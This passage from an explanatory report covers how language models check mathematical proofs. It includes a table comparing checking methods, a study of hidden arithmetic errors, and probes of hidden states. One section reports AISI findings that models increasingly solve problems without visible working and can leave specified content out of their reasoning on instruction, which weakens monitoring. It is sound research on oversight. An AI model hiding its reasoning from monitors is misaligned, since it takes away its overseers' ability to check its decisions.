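| Method | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole proof | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Every step written out in detail | 10 | 8 |

The strict method accepted none of the flawed proofs, which matters most if people will rely on the result. But there were only ten flawed proofs, so this could be partly luck. A checker that misses one flawed proof in five would still reject all ten about 11% of the time. The strict method classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same number as plain sentence-by-sentence checking, so most of the improvement seems to come from checking one sentence at a time. The three valid proofs it rejected relied on unstated conventions that specialists take for granted.

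Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly after a single instruction to find flaws or gaps. He suspects that the model's training data included public discussions of these problems. Other systems had written most of the proofs, so the experiment shows how well a strong model can check proofs in general rather than its own.

Some mathematical systems check their own proofs. In 2025 Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built one in which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a solution, looks for faults in it and revises it. Pandit and colleagues list it among the systems that reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Aletheia, a research agent from 2026, works in a similar cycle. It produced nine of the valid proofs in Sun's collection, but Sun selected the proofs, so that count doesn't show how often Aletheia succeeds.

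Aletheia also produced one of the flawed proofs. The proof passed Aletheia's own process, and GPT-5.4 accepted it under both of the simpler methods in the table, rejecting it only under the strict method. An error can therefore get past both the system that made it and a model from another developer. The successes of these systems show that a model can check its own work and do excellent mathematics, but measuring how much the checking contributes would require running the same systems without it.

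There is less evidence on frontier models than on small ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are more than a year old, and Sun's study did not compare how a model treats its own errors with how it treats others'. Current models are much better at mathematics and probably also at checking proofs. It is unclear whether they still accept their own errors more readily than others', because a stronger model makes fewer errors but may find the remaining ones harder to detect.

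### What the written reasoning leaves out

Even a perfect check of a model's written steps would not cover the computation behind them, and the two can differ a great deal. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. On school-level problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models left the mistake in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases. In one example, the reasoning ended with an answer of $20, but the model's final answer was $18, which was correct. The R1 models explicitly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases.

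The effect persisted on newly written problems, so the models had probably not just memorised the answers. It also persisted when the researchers masked the question, which suggests that the models were not simply ignoring their reasoning and solving the problem again. A step checker would have correctly rejected the reasoning in these cases, but its verdict would have been misleading about whether the answer was right.

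Silent recovery was rare when the mistakes were the models' own. On the original problems, right answers after wrong reasoning made up at most 1.9% of all answers. A likely reason is that the models easily recognise an inserted error such as 3 + 4 = 6, because they would hardly ever write it themselves, but their own mistakes look plausible to them. Experiments with inserted errors, including Tsui's, may therefore make self-correction look easier than it is in practice.

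A model may also write down no reasoning at all. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor these models are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote no working but solved problems estimated to take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way were estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

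Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models omit things without being told to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these changes are happening faster than they expected.

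Losing visible reasoning may not matter much for mathematics. If a model finds a proof without visible reasoning and then writes it out, a checker can still examine the proof, because its validity does not depend on how the model found it. The loss is more serious when people want to know how a model reached a decision, since a justification written afterwards may not accurately describe the reasoning behind it.

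One alternative is to examine the network's internal activity. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained small programs called probes to do this in two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Given one right attempt and one wrong one, the best-known type of probe picked the right one about 81% of the time. A program that used only simple features of the text, such as the number and length of sentences, did so 77–78% of the time. The researchers also tested whether probes could locate the step after which a model could no longer recover. No single probe was more accurate than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the text alone.
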